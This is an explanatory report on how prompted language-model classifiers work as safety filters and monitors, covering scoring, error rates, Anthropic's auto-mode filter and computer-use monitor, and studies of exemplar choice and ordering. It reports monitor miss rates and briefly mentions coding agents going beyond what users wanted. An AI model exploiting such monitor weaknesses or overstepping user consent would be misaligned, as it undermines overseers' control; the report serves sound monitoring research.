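# Reliability of few-shot prompted classifiers as safety monitors and filters

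## How a language model is prompted to act as a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, such as a user's message, a chatbot's reply or the log of an AI agent's actions, as harmful or harmless. The traditional way to build one is to collect thousands of labelled texts and train a model on them. A quicker way is to prompt a large language model, which leaves its weights unchanged. The developer writes the rule in ordinary English, puts it in the prompt along with the text to be classified, and asks for a one-word verdict. This is called a prompted classifier. It is zero-shot if the prompt contains the rule but no labelled examples, and few-shot if the prompt also contains a small number of labelled examples, known as exemplars.

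People use both kinds for the same jobs and often call both "prompted", so it takes some care to tell which kind a given result is about.

### One message, start to finish

The prompt below is a small few-shot classifier. It contains a policy, two exemplars for each label, and then the new text to classify. Its layout comes from Albert's *Building a moderation filter with Claude* (2024), a recipe for developers who use Claude, Anthropic's language model.

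```
Policy: A message is unsafe if it asks for help getting into an
account or device that the writer has no right to use.

Message: My ex changed her email password. How do I get back in?
Label: unsafe

Message: I forgot the PIN for my own tablet. How do I reset it?
Label: safe

Message: Write a text that looks like it came from a bank and
asks for a login code.
Label: unsafe

Message: How do banks spot fake login texts?
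Label: safe

Message: My father died last month. How do I get past the lock
on his phone?
Label:
```

The exemplars are close to the policy's boundary, with a forgotten PIN as an allowed case and an ex's password as a violation. OpenAI recommends this approach in its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which suggests four to six short examples near the decision boundary, some violating and some not. The last message is deliberately hard to classify because the writer may have inherited the phone or stolen it.

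A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given this prompt, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logit is 3.0 for "unsafe" and 3.8 for "safe", and the probabilities come out at 0.27 and 0.60. The other 0.13 is spread over tokens like "This" or a capitalised "Unsafe". The score ignores that remainder and compares only the two label words:

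$$s = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})} = \frac{0.27}{0.87} \approx 0.31$$

The sum in the denominator of $P$ cancels, which leaves $s = 1/(1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})})$. The score therefore depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is −0.8 here. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) uses this formula on zero-shot prompts, with "1" and "0" as the label words.

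Because of the division, a developer who logs only $s$ can't see how much total probability the model gave to the two labels. Probabilities of 0.0027 and 0.0060 would also give 0.31, although in that case the model was almost certainly about to write something other than a label, perhaps a refusal.

The classifier flags a message if its score $s$ is above a threshold. With the same model and prompt, the classifier lets the message about the father's phone through at a threshold of 0.5 but flags it at 0.2.

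Many simple implementations, including Albert's code, ignore the score and read only the output word. If the model always outputs its most likely token and that token is a label word, this amounts to a fixed threshold of 0.5. If the model samples its answer randomly according to the probabilities, it will label the same message "unsafe" in roughly three runs out of ten. In *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation*, Google Cloud advises developers to set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0. Without a score, developers can shift the balance of errors only by changing the prompt's wording. For example, Google Cloud's sample filter prompt includes the line "If you are unsure, say safe", and Anthropic tells one of its classifiers to "err on the side of blocking".

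The formula also stops working if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning usually settles the answer and the model then assigns nearly all the probability to the matching label. Martin and Roger therefore ask their reasoning classifiers to write down a score from 0 to 100. Some off-the-shelf tools return a confidence score directly. In the sample output of OpenAI's *Custom Prompt Check*, the tool flags a text because its confidence score of 0.85 is above the threshold of 0.7. Whether 85% of texts that score 0.85 are actually harmful is a separate question of calibration.

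### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer runs the classifier on 1,000 messages that people have already labelled.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the other 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 80 out of 125, or 64%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be far lower in traffic where harm is rare.

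All four numbers are calculated at a single threshold, while AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful message scores above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, and the harmful message scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scoring at random gives 0.5.

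AUROC makes classifiers easy to compare, but much of it reflects thresholds nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all harmless traffic. For their strongest classifiers, Martin and Roger switch to a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because deployed systems need low false-positive rates.

### Filters and monitors

The consequences of a false positive depend on what happens to a flagged item. A filter blocks the item, while a monitor lets it through or sees it only after the fact, then sends it for review.

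Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a prompted filter for Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worries that many have stopped paying attention. In auto mode, a prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, handles the approvals instead. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and answers yes or no in a single token. If the answer is to block, the same model reviews the same input again, this time with written reasoning, before the block takes effect. The classifier does not check file reads or edits to files inside the project.

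On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Because 52 cases is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval around the 17% is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous step but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent. For instance, "Clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

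A false positive causes little disruption in this design. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way, and the system stops and calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

A monitor takes up reviewers' time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, early 2025) describes the monitor that Anthropic built when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. A prompted model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries for each user and assigns a level of harm. Human reviewers look at the accounts rated as more harmful. A filter on single actions would not be enough, because someone testing a website and someone running a click farm (a scheme to defraud advertisers with fake clicks) may ask Claude to press the same button, and the difference only shows up over many interactions.

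Prompted classifiers have two main alternatives, both as monitors and as filters. One is the guard model, a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) to classify content as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma come with a built-in list of harms. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) are also fine-tuned, but like prompted classifiers, they take whatever policy the developer supplies at run time.

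A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its output. Tillman and Mossing (2025) point out in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* that a probe needs labelled data but takes almost no compute to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, combines probes with fine-tuned classifiers.

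### Who uses them, and with how many exemplars

Martin and Roger write that prompted language models are commonly used to detect users who seek help with something harmful and to watch AI agents for dangerous actions. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, Anthropic writes that its enforcement runs on "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models", which can add instructions that steer a reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it entirely. Claude Code's auto mode, once optional, is now on by default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

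Developers disclose much less about exemplars. The clearest case of few-shot prompting is Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, which audits an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked it, for example with instructions planted in a web page. AlignmentCheck is part of a suite that Meta uses in production, but *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes this component as "still experimental". The code is open source, but Meta's documentation does not give the number of exemplars.

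Anthropic has not published the number of labelled examples in its deployed classifiers' prompts, nor does it say which of its enforcement classifiers are prompted and which are fine-tuned. It describes the auto mode prompt as a fixed template with more than twenty default blocking rules and three slots that users can edit (what to trust, what to block, what to exempt), but does not mention whether the template includes labelled examples. Sumers and colleagues include "specific examples of harmful behaviors" in their monitor's prompt for each level of harm, but they withhold the exact text of the summarising prompt to make attacks harder. Those examples may also be descriptions of behaviour rather than labelled texts.

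Companies' guides for outside developers have the same ambiguity. Albert's recipe is few-shot in the strict sense, with four labelled posts from an imaginary rollercoaster forum, and he suggests examples mainly for cases where the written categories leave the boundary unclear. Anthropic's current guide, *Content moderation*, tells developers to begin by collecting examples of acceptable and unacceptable comments, but it uses them to work out the categories and test the prompt, and the prompts it prints are zero-shot.

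Google Cloud's sample filter lists types of input, rather than specific inputs, under its heading for examples of unsafe inputs, and examples of safe inputs are optional. Google Cloud's separate moderation prompt has no examples. OpenAI advises including four to six examples, but this advice is for gpt-oss-safeguard, a fine-tuned model. OpenAI's Custom Prompt Check has no field for examples, though a developer could paste some into the instructions.

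According to *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers define a forbidden topic with a name, a short definition and up to five sample phrases that should be blocked. Customers can choose to block matching text or only report it, so the same definition can be used for a filter or a monitor. AWS does not state there whether a prompted language model does the matching.

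Developers recommend few-shot prompting, and at least one large company has shipped it. But zero-shot prompts with a detailed policy are at least as common in what developers publish, and evidence about one method is only indirect evidence about the other.

### Why developers choose prompting

The main advantage of prompting a model is that it doesn't require assembling a training set. Martin and Roger say this is why prompted models are common, and Tillman and Mossing make the same point when they compare prompting with probes. This advantage matters most for new kinds of harm, where there may be only a handful of real cases to learn from.

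Developers can also change the policy by editing the prompt. Anthropic's moderation guide gives an example that uses a zero-shot prompt. The comment "It is a great time to invest in gold!" passes when the prompt contains only the names of the forbidden categories, one of which is "Specialized Advice". Once the developer adds a definition stating that this category covers guidance on investments, the same model flags the comment. With a conventional classifier, that change would have required relabelling data and retraining. Chennabasappa and colleagues stress that any developer who can write a prompt can make such an edit.

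A developer who doesn't need a training set still needs labelled data to find out how often the classifier is wrong. Anthropic and Google Cloud both advise measuring precision and recall, and NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* warns users of the company's guardrail software that the sample prompts are only a starting point and need further evaluation before production use.

Longer prompts also cost more to run. Anthropic estimates that moderating a billion short posts a month would cost $3,610 with its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 and $180,500 with Claude Opus 5. The input portion of these estimates covers only the posts, at about 29 tokens each. OpenAI's early tests for gpt-oss-safeguard suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best. Sending a 400-token policy with every post would raise Haiku's monthly input cost from $2,860 to about $42,900, and four exemplars of 25 tokens each would add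 another $10,000.

Developers can reduce this by caching the fixed part of the prompt, so that the model does not process it again each time, or by judging several posts in one call, which Anthropic warns may slightly lower quality. Tillman and Mossing suggest that anyone checking one text against many policies put the text first and the policy question last, so that the model processes the text once and only the short question changes. OpenAI runs small, high-recall classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to its policy-reading model.

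## Whether labelled examples improve the classifier

The exemplars in the prompt about locked phones and forgotten passwords show the possible answers ("safe" and "unsafe"), the format (one word after "Label:") and the kind of text to expect (short messages about accounts and devices). They also show the policy's boundary between safe and unsafe messages. A developer can specify the first three in a sentence or two of instructions, which current models usually follow without exemplars. The boundary is harder to put into words, so exemplars help a safety classifier most by showing where it lies.

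### Whether models learn the rule from the labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that the models of the time made little use of the labels. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, including some for hate speech. Each prompt contained 16 examples, first with the correct labels and then with random ones. The random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification tasks.

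Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the exemplars' texts with unrelated sentences lowered most of the models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the text. Exemplars with no labels were about as useful as no exemplars, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that exemplars mostly help a model identify a task it already learned in pretraining. They also noted that exemplars may therefore not work for a task whose rule the model hasn't already learned. Classifying text under a developer's unusual safety policy is a task of this kind.

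*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) showed a few months later that the average hides large differences between tasks. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every 1% of the example labels that were wrong. On posts from a white supremacist forum, it fell by about 0.8 points. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, scored up to 80 points lower on those posts when all the labels were wrong than when they were all correct.

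These findings can be reconciled. In a task with two classes, random labels are right about half the time, while entirely wrong labels consistently demonstrate the opposite rule, and a model that loses 80 points has learned that rule very well. Also, most of the datasets on which the labels hardly mattered were ones the model could barely do anyway, and including them lowers the average effect of the labels.

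Later experiments with reversed labels suggest that whether labelled examples help also depends on the model's size and training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models could follow reversed labels, while small models kept to the labels' ordinary meaning. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, weakened this ability. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models that saw film reviews with reversed sentiment labels gave the reversed answer about 52% of the time, roughly chance, so the examples confused them without teaching them the new rule.

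Many safety policies depart in places from the ordinary meanings of "safe" and "unsafe", for instance by banning investment advice, though no real policy swaps the two. A few labelled examples may not be enough to override what a small model already associates with these words.

### Random exemplars on harassment and violence

In April 2025, Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, tested whether labelled examples improve performance on a moderation task. They used a snapshot of GPT-4o, now an old model, and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for OpenAI's moderation categories. The passages include single prompts and whole conversations, in English and other languages. The harassment test set had 149 violating passages and 373 others, and the violence test set had 222 and 300.

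In the zero-shot prompt, Tillman and Mossing asked the model whether the passage contained harassment (or violence) and told it to answer "Yes" or "No". For the few-shot version, they drew between 1 and 32 labelled passages at random and repeated the same template for each, with the correct answer filled in. They scored each test passage by the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits and calculated the AUROC from those scores.

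Exemplars did not improve performance, and on the moderation categories it tended to get worse as the number of exemplars grew. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the exemplars contained little information that GPT-4o lacked, or that the model could not extract the information they did contain. They also suggest that prompt length may have hurt performance, since the passages often run to hundreds of tokens and models tend to do worse on very long prompts. At 300 tokens each, 32 exemplars would put nearly 10,000 tokens before the passage the model has to judge.

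They add that a different dataset or better prompt engineering might change the result. One such change would be to choose the examples deliberately instead of at random. A random draw can easily consist of only blatant violations and plainly innocent chat, which give the classifier little guidance on borderline cases.

The prompt named the category but did not define it, so the exemplars were the only evidence in the prompt of what OpenAI includes in it. This makes the lack of any benefit more striking, unless GPT-4o had already learned OpenAI's categories in training. In that case, the result is weak evidence about how exemplars would work with an outside developer's policy. Tillman and Mossing's experiment measured performance by AUROC, which stays the same if exemplars raise every score by the same amount. A classifier with a fixed threshold would then flag more messages, both harmful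 and harmless, but the experiment could not detect such a shift.

### A written policy against past decisions

That shift shows up clearly in a study from September 2026. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared exemplars with a detailed written policy. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. Two of the researchers labelled every post and a third settled most of the disagreements. The posts come in four sets of 1,000:

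- a random sample of ordinary posts, of which 2.7% are harmful
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful
- posts that closely resemble those but that Bluesky had left alone, of which 35% are harmful
- posts from verified organisations, none of them harmful

The zero-shot prompt contained a policy of about 3,000 words. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers reconstructed them, largely from the documentation of the image classifier it uses. The few-shot prompt replaced this policy with a one-sentence description of each label, ten exemplars for each of nine harmful labels, and ten safe posts. The total of 100 exemplars is more than "few-shot" usually means. Open-weight models could not fit that many in one prompt, so the researchers split the job into three calls with 30 to 50 exemplars each, and flagged a post if any call flagged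 it.

They chose the exemplars at random, by taking the most typical posts for each label ("prototypical"), or by looking up the posts most similar to the one under review. Prototypical exemplars worked best. The table gives the results on the random sample, including F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is low if either is low.

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
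|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| | Prototypical exemplars | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Prototypical exemplars | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Written policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| | Prototypical exemplars | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Gemini performed about equally well with the two prompts. For Gemma and GPT-5.6, the labelled examples greatly raised recall and lowered precision. The random sample contains only about two dozen harmful posts, so Gemma's gain in recall there amounts to roughly six posts. But the same pattern appeared in the posts resembling moderated ones, which include around 350 harmful posts. There, Gemma's recall rose from 0.88 to 0.98 and its precision fell from 0.75 to 0.70, while GPT-5.6's recall rose from 0.86 to 0.95 and its precision fell from 0.72 to 0.63. Splitting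 the job into three calls gives a model three chances to flag a post, which may explain part of Gemma's shift. The researchers describe the split only for open-weight models, though, so it probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

A developer could get a similar trade-off by lowering the threshold on a zero-shot classifier. Because the study compares single verdicts rather than scores, it can't show whether the labelled examples made the models better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones or just more likely to flag any post.

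The comparison also somewhat favours the written policy. The researchers labelled the test posts using Bluesky's written definitions, but the examples have labels from Bluesky's moderation service, and the researchers judged about one in six of the posts flagged by the service to be safe. A model that learned perfectly from the examples would therefore still have some of its answers scored as wrong.

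#### Why similar exemplars caused over-flagging

On ModerationBench, showing the model the past cases that most resembled the new one was the worst of the three methods for choosing examples. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on the random sample was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with the most similar ones. The label "rude" was the main source of false positives, with 523 under prototypical examples and 1,247 under similar ones. Llama 4 flagged 31% of the posts from verified organisations, all of which were harmless.

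Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the models matched posts on superficial features such as individual words. Their retrieval method probably encouraged this, because it returned the ten nearest posts for every harmful label, however poor the match. For a harmless post with a swear word in it, an open-weight model's prompt would therefore contain thirty flagged posts (ten each for "rude", "intolerance" and "threat") and only ten safe ones. The safe exemplars came from newsrooms, universities and other organisations, which rarely post like ordinary users. The prompt would therefore contain far more evidence that swearing gets posts flagged than that it is often fine.

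Even prototypical exemplars had some of this effect. When given exemplars, Gemma flagged 27 Bluesky-moderated posts that it called safe under the written policy. The researchers themselves labelled 22 of them safe, including mild insults such as "You're going to hell".

#### Cost

Labelling all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $41 with the full written policy, $113 with prototypical exemplars and $494 with the exemplars most similar to each post. The figures for GPT-5.6 were $63, $2,001 and $2,553. Gemma ran about 6.5 times slower with prototypical exemplars than with the policy, and about 16 times slower with similar ones. Similar exemplars are the most expensive because they change with every post, so the model can't reuse a cached prompt. Many of the exemplars contained images, which use many tokens, so the increases would be much smaller for a classifier of short texts.

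Examples of harmful content can also trigger the model provider's own filters. Google's safeguards blocked 11.4% of requests to Gemini on the moderated posts when the prompt included examples, compared with at most 0.7% under the written policy. Refusals were most common on sexual content.

### Studies in which exemplars helped

The first Llama Guard, from December 2023, is an early positive case, though it is a guard model and not a general-purpose one. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Meta's own list of harms, then tested whether prompting alone could adapt it to OpenAI's list. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, covers all thresholds but puts more weight on precision. On OpenAI's moderation test set of 1,680 texts, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt and 0.847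 with OpenAI's. Adding category descriptions and two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's own moderation tool.

The exemplars may not account for all of the 0.025 gain over the zero-shot prompt. The paper is inconsistent about whether the zero-shot prompt already included short descriptions, and if it didn't, adding them could explain part of the improvement. Inan and colleagues mixed unsafe exemplars with "hard negatives", which are harmless texts that are easy to mistake for violations. Using posts from universities to illustrate "safe" is nearly the opposite approach.

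Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, got a much larger gain from similar exemplars, the kind that did so badly on ModerationBench. Their classifier checks images against eleven policies, with 16 labelled images for each. To build a database of precedents, the model captions each labelled image, decides whether it breaks the policy and gives a short reason. The system stores the record if the verdict matches the human label. Otherwise, the model criticises and rewrites its caption, then tries again. These retries raise the share of labelled images that yield a usable precedent from 75% to 90%. When a new image arrives, the system finds the most similar stored image and adds that precedent's policy and reasoning to the prompt.

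The baseline was a zero-shot prompt with the definitions of all eleven policies. Yang and colleagues call it "in-context learning", though that term usually implies examples in the prompt. Precedents raised F1 from 0.584 to 0.726 for GPT-4o, from 0.569 to 0.691 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 0.552 to 0.613 for LLaVA, a smaller open model.

Much of this gain came from narrowing down the policies. The baseline prompt lists eleven definitions, while the precedent prompt contains only the one attached to the retrieved case. When GPT-4o was told in advance which single policy to check, its F1 was 0.712 without precedents and 0.771 with them. This reduced the advantage of precedents from 0.142 to 0.059, which is still sizeable for a single retrieved case. For LLaVA, the remaining advantage was only 0.015.

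In the same study, LLaVA's F1 fell from 0.552 with the definitions alone to 0.336 when the researchers added randomly chosen examples with captions and reasons.

### What separates the cases

Exemplars appear to help most when compared with a weak zero-shot prompt, which explains part of the disagreement. In *Case as Judge* (2026), a fixed set of exemplars raised precision and recall by 9 to 22 points over a zero-shot classifier that scored around 50% on most categories. On ModerationBench, exemplars improved the strongest models when the alternative was a one-sentence description of each label, but not when it was the full policy. Similarly, *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) found that, for two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, a policy drafted by a language model with the help of web research gave a higher F1 than human-written exemplars in all five categories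 of OpenAI's moderation data. Exemplars are therefore likely to help less when a developer can write a detailed policy.

This doesn't explain Tillman and Mossing's result, because their prompt contained no definition. A likelier explanation is that harassment and violence are familiar ideas. Yang and colleagues' scores for individual policies support this. One of their policies bans images about health, including the prevention and treatment of disease, which few people would call "unsafe". GPT-4o scored 0.27 on that policy with the definition in its prompt and 0.74 with a precedent. Its score rose from 0.29 to 0.66 on spam and from 0.52 to 0.78 on political content. The gains on hate, harassment and self-harm were all below 0.04, and the score on sexual content fell slightly. Illegal activity is an exception, because it is a familiar kind of harm and the score still rose by 0.37. Overall,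 the pattern fits Min and colleagues' conclusion about much older models. One encouraging difference is that the examples did help with rules that differ from what a model would assume.

The effect of length is harder to isolate because none of these studies varied the length of the exemplars while keeping everything else fixed. Exemplars did worst on familiar harms in two sets of results, one using up to 32 long passages and the other up to 100 posts with images. Llama Guard's prompt had two to four exemplars per category, and Yang and colleagues added a short written explanation of one case. These results are consistent with long prompts hurting performance, but the shorter prompts also contained better-chosen exemplars.

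How well the examples are chosen probably matters more than how many there are. Choosing them by similarity helped in one study and hurt in another because the searches could return different things. Yang and colleagues' database held both violations and harmless images under each policy, so the nearest precedent could support allowing an image. Each precedent came with an explanation too, which may make the model less likely to copy a verdict because of a superficial resemblance. Yang and colleagues also found that a poor match was worse than none. When they searched by caption, always adding the closest precedent raised F1 by 11 points, while adding only precedents above a fixed similarity threshold raised it by 17. The ModerationBench search had to return ten flagged posts per label, even when no relevant ones existed.

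None of these experiments tests the prompt design that developers recommend, which is a full written policy plus a handful of short, hand-picked cases on either side of the policy's boundary. Llama Guard comes closest, but it is a fine-tuned model from 2023. Tillman and Mossing used random exemplars and no written policy, and Majumdar and colleagues used exemplars in place of the detailed policy. The negative results are good evidence against filling a prompt with whatever labelled data is at hand, but much weaker evidence against including four well-chosen borderline cases.

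Stronger models seem to gain less from labelled examples. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared prompts with no examples and prompts with four on ordinary text classification, such as sorting news articles by topic. Examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1 to 3%, and by nearly 4% on a more subjective task, detecting sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often improved by more than 10%, although it got 4% worse on one task. The larger gain on sarcasm may not carry over to safety judgements, even though these are often subjective too. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* found that, in its small models, examples were least dependable in categories such as harassment and violence.

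Exemplars can also do more harm to weaker models. On ModerationBench, Gemini produced 4 to 23 false positives on the random sample, depending on how the researchers chose the exemplars. Gemma 3, an older open model, flagged 28% of the same posts with prototypical exemplars and 55% with similar ones. A small model may benefit from four short exemplars and still perform badly with forty long ones.

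Models that reason in writing before they answer may need examples even less. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), strong models given eight worked examples usually did no better on reasoning tasks than with a zero-shot prompt, and the examples mainly standardised the format of the answer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked examples from the datasets significantly lowered the performance of models specialised in reasoning, perhaps because imitating the examples' style distracted them from the problem. This is only indirect evidence about moderation, because a good enough model can find the correct answer to a reasoning problem by itself, whereas a developer's decision about where to draw the line has to be in the prompt, as a rule or an example.

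## How the choice and order of examples change the verdict

Examples can also make a verdict depend on things unrelated to the policy, such as which example comes last. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), where GPT-3 had to label film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Each prompt contained four labelled reviews, and reordering them could raise the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

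Order matters partly because most language models process text from left to right, so the model's representation of each example can depend only on the text before it. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that left-to-right models are more sensitive to order than models in which each example's representation can depend on all the other examples.

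### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases:

- **Majority-label bias:** the model favours the label that most of the exemplars have.
- **Recency bias:** it favours the labels nearest the end of the prompt.
- **Common-token bias:** it favours label words that are common in its training data.

Common-token bias affects zero-shot classifiers too. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". "Safe" is a much more common word than "unsafe", so a safety classifier may be slightly biased towards labelling content safe.

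The prompt about locked phones can also show how the other two biases interact. If another violation replaces the exemplar about the forgotten PIN, three of the four exemplars are labeled "unsafe".

| Order of the labels | Majority-label bias | Recency bias |
|---|---|---|
| safe, unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | towards "unsafe" | towards "unsafe" |
| unsafe, unsafe, unsafe, safe | towards "unsafe" | towards "safe" |

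A few-shot classifier can favor both the most common label among its examples and the label that comes last. These biases add up when the two labels are the same and conflict when they differ. Zhao and colleagues tested a conflicting case, with three positive reviews followed by a negative one. GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although only half of them were, so the recency bias outweighed the majority bias.

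Both biases act roughly like a constant $b$ added to the difference between the logits:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} + b)}}$$

The message about the father's phone had a logit difference of −0.8 and a score of 0.31. Suppose the top order adds 1.2 to the logit difference and the bottom order subtracts 1.0. The score becomes 0.60 with the top order and 0.14 with the bottom order, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags the message only with the top order.

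If every message's score shifts by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, and a developer can correct the shift by moving the threshold. For one prompt that leaned towards "positive", Zhao and colleagues calculated that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. They also proposed estimating the shift without labelled data, by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A". The risk is greatest when a developer edits the exemplars but keeps the old threshold.

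### How large the effect is

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with between 0.1 and 175 billion parameters. On film reviews, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts on this task was 0.6 points for the largest model and 10.7 for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. But when the task was to distinguish subjective sentences from objective ones, the largest model's standard deviation was 7.3 points. The smaller model's was only 2.9 points, because its accuracy was at chance with almost any prompt.

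Lu and colleagues found no order that was good in general. One order scored 88.7% with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Correcting for that raised average accuracy greatly, but accuracy still varied widely between orders, so a constant bias toward one label is only part of the problem.

The choice of exemplars can lower accuracy as much as their order can. Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, drew 30 random sets of four exemplars for a small GPT-2 model. On each of four tasks, the best and worst sets differed in accuracy by more than 30 points, and on three of the tasks the worst set did worse than guessing. On a task with six types of question, for example, it scored 10.0%, while random guessing would score 16.7%. Choosing the best of the 24 orders for each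 set raised accuracy by 8.1 points on average, but the bad sets still did poorly. On news topics, accuracy still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6%. Accuracy also varied with two small versions of GPT-3, though much less on two-label tasks than on tasks with four or six labels.

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer models: 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. It measured accuracy for all 100 combinations of ten exemplar sets and ten orders. The average standard deviation was 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the set changed. On classification tasks, where the prompts had 8 to 28 exemplars, the choice of exemplars mattered only about 9% more than their order.

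A standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders, which is far smaller than in 2021. Some cases are much worse than the averages, though. Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across orders when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics. GPT-5 nano's was 6.1 on the same task but only 1.3 on newspaper topics.

All these studies report accuracy, which can hide the changes that matter most for a filter. Suppose one order of examples gives 95% recall with a 15% false positive rate, and another gives 85% recall with a 5% false positive rate. On a test set that is half harmful, both are 90% accurate. In real traffic, the first would block three times as many harmless messages.

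#### Does it shrink with capability?

Larger models are steadier on average, but the trend is uneven. In Li and colleagues' results, the spread across orders fell from 2.2 points to 1.2 as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the Llama 3 family, however, the 8-billion-parameter model was less steady than the 1-billion-parameter one. Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much as model size. For example, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was steady on film reviews but unsteady on subjectivity. The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025 and don't include the strongest ones of that year.

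More exemplars may make verdicts more stable, although earlier work by Zhao and colleagues still saw high variance with 16. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that prompts with very many exemplars are less sensitive to shuffling than short ones. The benefit may not extend to classifiers that write out their reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that adding exemplars makes classification less sensitive to order, but that adding worked examples to reasoning tasks makes them more sensitive.

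*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity to prompt changes drops substantially when the number of exemplars goes from zero to one. A developer who removes exemplars to avoid order effects may therefore end up with a classifier that depends more on the exact wording of the policy.

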